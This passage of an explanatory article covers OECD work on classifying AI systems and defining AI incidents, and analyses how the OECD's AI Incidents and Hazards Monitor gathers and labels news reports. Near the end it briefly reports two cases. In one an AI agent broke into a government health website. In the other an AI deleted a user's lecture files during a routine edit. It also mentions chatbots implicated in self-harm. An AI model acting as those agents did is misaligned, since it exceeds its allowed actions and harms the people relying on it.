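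The OECD has addressed general-purpose systems mostly through separate projects. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists an OECD report on language models from April 2023 and a set of AI capability indicators from June 2025. It gives an update date for the AI Principles but only the original 2022 date for the classification framework. The OECD also runs a voluntary scheme in which organisations report how they manage AI risks, linked to a code of conduct that the G7 drew up in response to generative AI. According to IT-Online, the OECD has since streamlined the reporting process to make it easier for smaller companies. The scheme covers an organisation's practices, which a company can describe without knowing every use of its model.

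In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper on AI agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. The paper collects the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Luis Aranda, who had also helped draft the classification framework, prepared the paper with Kasumi Sugimoto, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. A dedicated OECD expert group developed the work, according to the Observatory's post *What agentic AI is and does*.

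The paper is meant to clarify concepts, which is useful when companies call very different products "agents". It does not solve the problem with the 2022 autonomy scale. An agent might search the web freely, need approval to spend money and have no access to a company's payroll. A single autonomy level for the whole system would hide those differences, so a regulator would do better to classify each type of action separately.

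The European Union met the same problem while drafting its AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, and Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes how ChatGPT's success in late 2022 forced negotiators to accommodate models with many shifting purposes. A later study for the EU, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, breaks the Act's term "general-purpose AI model" into measurable elements. It proposes testing models in four areas, including logical reasoning and language comprehension, and combining the results. This is close to what Grobelnik's scheme calls for, since it links a legal term to technical measurements. Generality is an easier case than fairness, because it concerns what a model can do.

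### Grobelnik's views on regulation and human rights

Grobelnik favours regulating AI according to risk. In *AI Regulation* he calls this approach "pragmatic and practical" and illustrates it with the EU's pyramid of four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. His comment is a brief note on a slide and doesn't compare the approach with alternatives such as liability rules or licensing. The classification framework was supposed to lead to the OECD's own risk assessment method. The 2021 draft included an illustrative version, but the final report left the method to future work, and Grobelnik's slides still described it as work in progress in 2025.

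His other main lesson from OECD policymaking is that technology develops faster than policymakers can regulate it. His earlier deck predicted that the EU would adopt its AI Act in 2022, but adoption took until 2024, and by then general-purpose chatbots had changed what the law needed to cover. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of 11 laws and policy frameworks, including the OECD's Recommendation, similarly concludes that such texts repeatedly miss the design decisions that determine whether an AI agent causes harm.

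The 2025 slides also list six properties of AI systems that could endanger human rights:

- **Complexity:** systems, including networks of AI agents, can work at a scale that people cannot manage.
- **Opacity:** a model's internal workings may suit a machine but give people no explanation.
- **Speed:** machines react faster than people can.
- **Autonomous decisions:** a system may act without a person when human and machine values diverge.
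- **Unclear accountability:** many parties stand between a system's design and its effects.
- **Lack of robustness:** it is hard to guarantee stable results.

These notes, too, are not a worked-out theory. Read literally, the entry on autonomy attributes autonomous decisions to a "misalignment" of values. Grobelnik more likely means that such decisions become dangerous when values diverge, since a company can remove human oversight just to save money. The list also goes further than the 2022 framework, which has criteria for autonomy and explainability but none for how fast a system acts.

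Grobelnik supports the point about speed by claiming that computers become about four times faster every year. This matches a statement he quotes from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language model processing had become a million times faster over roughly a decade. Huang's figure is weak evidence about the speed of computers in general, because it includes gains from better algorithms and software and because his company sells the chips. However, the argument about human reaction times does not depend on the exact rate.

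In interviews, he has talked more about how AI's benefits are distributed than about these risks. In 2021 he told GOV.SI that AI was "only a collection of mathematical and computer tools", but that he expected it to make some jobs redundant. He argued that society would sooner or later need a new social contract to prevent problems with the distribution of wealth. His example was fruit-picking robots, which would cut farmers' costs but leave some workers without an income.

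By the end of 2025 he was also concerned about access to high-end AI. In an interview with the Slovenian news site Siol.net, summarised in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Strategic Access to AI* (2025), he called this access a strategic issue, given the dominance of the United States and China. He supported a government plan for a national platform that would give citizens and businesses premium models instead of less reliable free ones, partly to make it easier for start-ups and researchers to use AI.

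## Tracking AI incidents through the news

The Jožef Stefan Institute's work for the Observatory uses data that other organisations already collect, whereas the classification framework needs people to describe each AI system by hand. According to the OECD, the institute's AI laboratory supplies the site's live metrics, using data from the scientific publisher Elsevier, Microsoft Research, the software platform GitHub, LinkedIn and Event Registry, a service that gathers and groups news articles. Users can therefore follow a new technique from research papers to software, jobs and news coverage, alongside the Observatory's records of national AI policies.

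The Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory* (2020) reports that the institute prepared visualisations of live data for the launch in February 2020, and that data on companies, jobs and skills were expected to follow. Dunja Mladenić later represented the institute on a panel of data partners when the OECD launched indicators on AI education, jobs, skills and software, according to the Jozef Stefan Institute's *Dunja Mladenic at OECD panel at International Conference on AI in Work*. The news data became the basis for tracking harm because many incidents become public only through the news.

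### What counts as an incident

The expert group on AI incidents that Grobelnik co-chaired worked on definitions and a common way of reporting incidents. At the same time, it worked on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD describes as a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, published the definitions that May. They drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, as well as on discussions with the experts and government delegates. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four classes of harm:

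- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial losses

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, a self-driving car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while a near miss is a hazard.

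The definition of an incident counts deliberate misuse as "use", so it covers a scam the OECD describes, in which fraudsters used deepfakes of Brad Pitt to take €830,000 from a woman. It also covers harm from the interaction of several AI agents and harm during development, such as breaching copyright to train a model.

Perset and Aranda also define a *serious* incident, such as one that causes a death, and an AI *disaster*, which may exceed a community's ability to cope. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident, so a day-long power cut might not qualify unless it also led to a death or other serious harm. Their definition of a serious incident follows the one in the draft EU AI Act. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, object that the Act's definition leaves out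 many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

### The common reporting framework

The 2025 report by Perset and colleagues lists what an incident report should contain. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the classification framework, AIM, an OECD portal on product recalls, and the AI Incident Database, a separate collection whose editors review each entry. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four sources or added an essential detail. That left 29 criteria in eight groups, five of which come from the classification framework.

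The seven mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the AI system's connection to the incident. The last is especially useful because a news story can mention AI without showing that it contributed to the harm.

The framework is only a template, and each country decides whether reporting is compulsory. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York, whose law takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to a few leading developers, and none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. News coverage therefore remains the public's main record of harm from AI.

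### How AIM works

The OECD released a test version of AIM in 2023. Grobelnik already knew its source of news well, having co-written a 2014 paper on Event Registry with Gregor Leban, Blaž Fortuna and Janez Brank. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps, which the OECD has used since November 2024:

1. AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. An event is a group of articles about the same happening, and about 1,000 AI-related events arrive each day.
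2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, this time from its content. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and AIM drops it if none of them describes an incident or a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from high-ranking outlets and writes a title, a summary and other details, such as the country and the type of harm. Some of the categories come from the classification framework.
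5. AIM compares the summary with existing entries and finds the ten most similar. The model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them or needs its own entry.

In the OECD's example of the third step, the models initially label an event an incident, but two of its three articles describe a hazard, so the label changes to hazard. This could happen if a summary implied that a hospital's software had harmed patients, while two of the articles reported that doctors had caught the error in time.

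The vote is a sensible check on misleading summaries, but it counts articles rather than independent sources. If two newspapers copy the same mistaken agency report, they outvote a third that checked the facts. Ranking outlets doesn't solve this, because AIM has judged their reputation by web traffic, and a popular outlet can be wrong.

The system runs daily and adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD acknowledges that AIM is likely to treat later articles as separate events. This matters because a lawsuit or official inquiry can bring an incident back into the news months later.

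### Why the totals are hard to compare

By the end of August 2024, the OECD's AIM had collected 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 articles going back to 2014, according to *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovenian conference paper by Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues on the occurrence of AI incidents. On 12 November 2026, AIM showed about 18,935, an increase of 47%. This increase does not measure how much more often AI caused harm.

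The main reason is that the method changed in November 2024. Before then, AIM used older machine learning techniques and analysed only headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs. The OECD is also reclassifying the older entries with the new method, so the historical figures keep changing.

The effect seems to have been large. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026, only 1,647 more than the total for August 2024. Yet according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, AIM was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, a rate of nearly 4,000 a year. The OECD must have removed or merged many older entries.

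The OECD's methodology page gives an average of about 10 new entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The lower figure matches the rate in 2025, and the higher one matches the rate in late 2026, when the total on the OECD's *AIM* had reached about 19,438 by 28 November, a rise of roughly 31 a day. Part of this increase may again come from the method. AIM's explanations of its labels now include two further categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", which the methodology page does not describe.

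One way to adjust for growing interest in AI is to divide the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI-related news events. According to a note on AIM's front page, incidents and hazards have become less common by this measure, even though they seem to be getting more attention. A lower ratio doesn't mean that AI has become safer, because a surge of stories about AI companies' share prices would also lower it.

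The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses proportions. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing, others' is shrinking, and some themes attract attention intermittently. A theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises, so the study is better evidence of what journalists cover than of which dangers are receding.

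### Grobelnik's reading of the trend

Grobelnik interpreted the data at an OECD conference on 12 December 2024, in a session on AI incidents (OECD, *Conference Agenda*, 2024). The fullest account is second-hand, from *Learning from AI incidents*, a post on the blog The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy by someone who followed the session. According to the post, he said that incidents had increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but that most of the new ones were "soft" incidents, in which nobody was physically hurt. He also said that harmful content had become cheap to make, and that incidents with deaths had not increased, perhaps because people had not yet given AI systems much autonomy.

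His 2024 paper supports the first point. It cites an analysis that classed 96% of incidents as non-physical, but warns that these can include harassment, addiction and serious financial loss. The explanation for the lack of deaths was presented as speculation, and AIM's entries from 2026 allow a rough test of it.

AI agents now appear in AIM as a cause of harm. One entry from November 2026 describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website in June. The government announced an AI safety regulator afterwards. AIM rates the agent's autonomy at the highest level. In another entry, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus during a routine editing task, although the files were later recovered. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) also noticed a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" early in the year.

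These cases fit Grobelnik's view that autonomy matters, but the harm was digital. Some of the deaths that journalists have linked to AI involved chatbots that could only talk. In AIM's US entries for 2024 and 2025, Mengesha and colleagues identified four separate cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm involving conversational AI. The chatbots' role is often disputed in court, but a system doesn't need the power to act on its own to be implicated in a death, so limited autonomy is at best a partial explanation.

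Grobelnik also pointed out that AIM covers only civilian life, so its figures cannot show how many people military AI kills. AIM now lists some military developments as hazards, including Japan's deployment of AI-guided interceptor drones and the Pentagon's work on automatic target identification, but these entries describe equipment and plans and give no casualty counts.

He said AIM could also miss incidents that journalists did not report in English, and he wanted it to cover more languages. Smaller incidents might not reach the news at all.

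### Errors in AIM's entries

In Grobelnik's paper, a search for Slovenia returned two entries, one of which was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions. Its only apparent connection to the country was an article that said Microsoft's electricity consumption the previous year was "beating Slovenia easily". The paper uses this example to demonstrate the search function, but it also shows that a passing comparison could place an incident in the wrong country.

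This happened under the old method, but the language models make mistakes too. In November 2026 AIM labelled possible job cuts at the software company SAP as an incident, although according to its own summary, SAP was only considering them. Under the OECD's definitions, a harm that has not happened yet can at most be a hazard. Two other entries from the same month date recent events in South Korea to 2023, which is almost certainly wrong.

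Many of the hazards in AIM are statements about AI rather than events. Its entries for late November include a JP Morgan forecast of job losses, a researcher's prediction of catastrophe and a speech by the Pope about military AI. One can defend these labels because the definition requires only that harm be plausible. However, Perset and Aranda's definition concerns the development, use or malfunction of AI systems, and a speech about AI is none of these. A user who wants to count near misses would have to remove such entries by hand.

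Duplicates distort the figures even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD acknowledges many of these limits. It calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", does not independently verify the articles, and warns of errors and omissions. At the launch, it described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". Mengesha and colleagues agree that under-reporting is severe. They think even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

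### Separating harm from attention

Even a database without errors would leave a harder problem, because the number of reported incidents depends on how likely AI is to cause harm each time people use it, how much they use it, and how likely journalists are to report the harm. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to separate these factors, though they share three authors and so are not independent. One of the three, Sean McGregor of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, also contributed to the OECD's reports on incidents.

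Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately. They call a trend "escalating" if exposure and the rate of harm are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the rate is falling. They have two more categories for cases where exposure is falling, and they don't classify a trend when the evidence is too weak.

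Their main example is again chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025 they estimate 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The count alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though the rate suggests they had become safer per conversation.

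These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. After allowing for uncertainty, the authors give "mitigating" a probability of only 59%. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six phases for each type of AI incident, based on how health agencies track epidemics. The first three are no known cases, rare cases and rapid growth. Incidents may then settle at a high level, and controls may later reduce them or make them rare again. An expert panel would choose the phase after looking at data adjusted for reporting delays, exposure and media attention.

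They tested the idea on 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, because California requires companies to report collisions and has records of how far the cars drive. They concluded that statistical models were inadequate on their own but could help experts reach a judgement. The average reporting delay was 170 days, far longer than AIM's four-day window.

The approach is less convincing for deepfakes, where nobody has equivalent records. The paper estimates exposure from the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular software projects. This number measures interest among programmers, and many fraudsters may use other tools.

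Using expert panels also means accepting a judgement that other experts might dispute. But it may be more practical than waiting for data precise enough for Mengesha and colleagues' method, especially when a government must quickly decide whether a new type of harm needs attention.

Grobelnik and his co-authors proposed improvements in 2024, including comparing several independent sources, detecting fake news automatically and checking some entries by hand. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, and is developing a process for people to submit incidents using the common reporting framework. These additions should fill some of the gaps in news coverage, but researchers would still not know how many people use each AI system, which they need to calculate a rate of harm.
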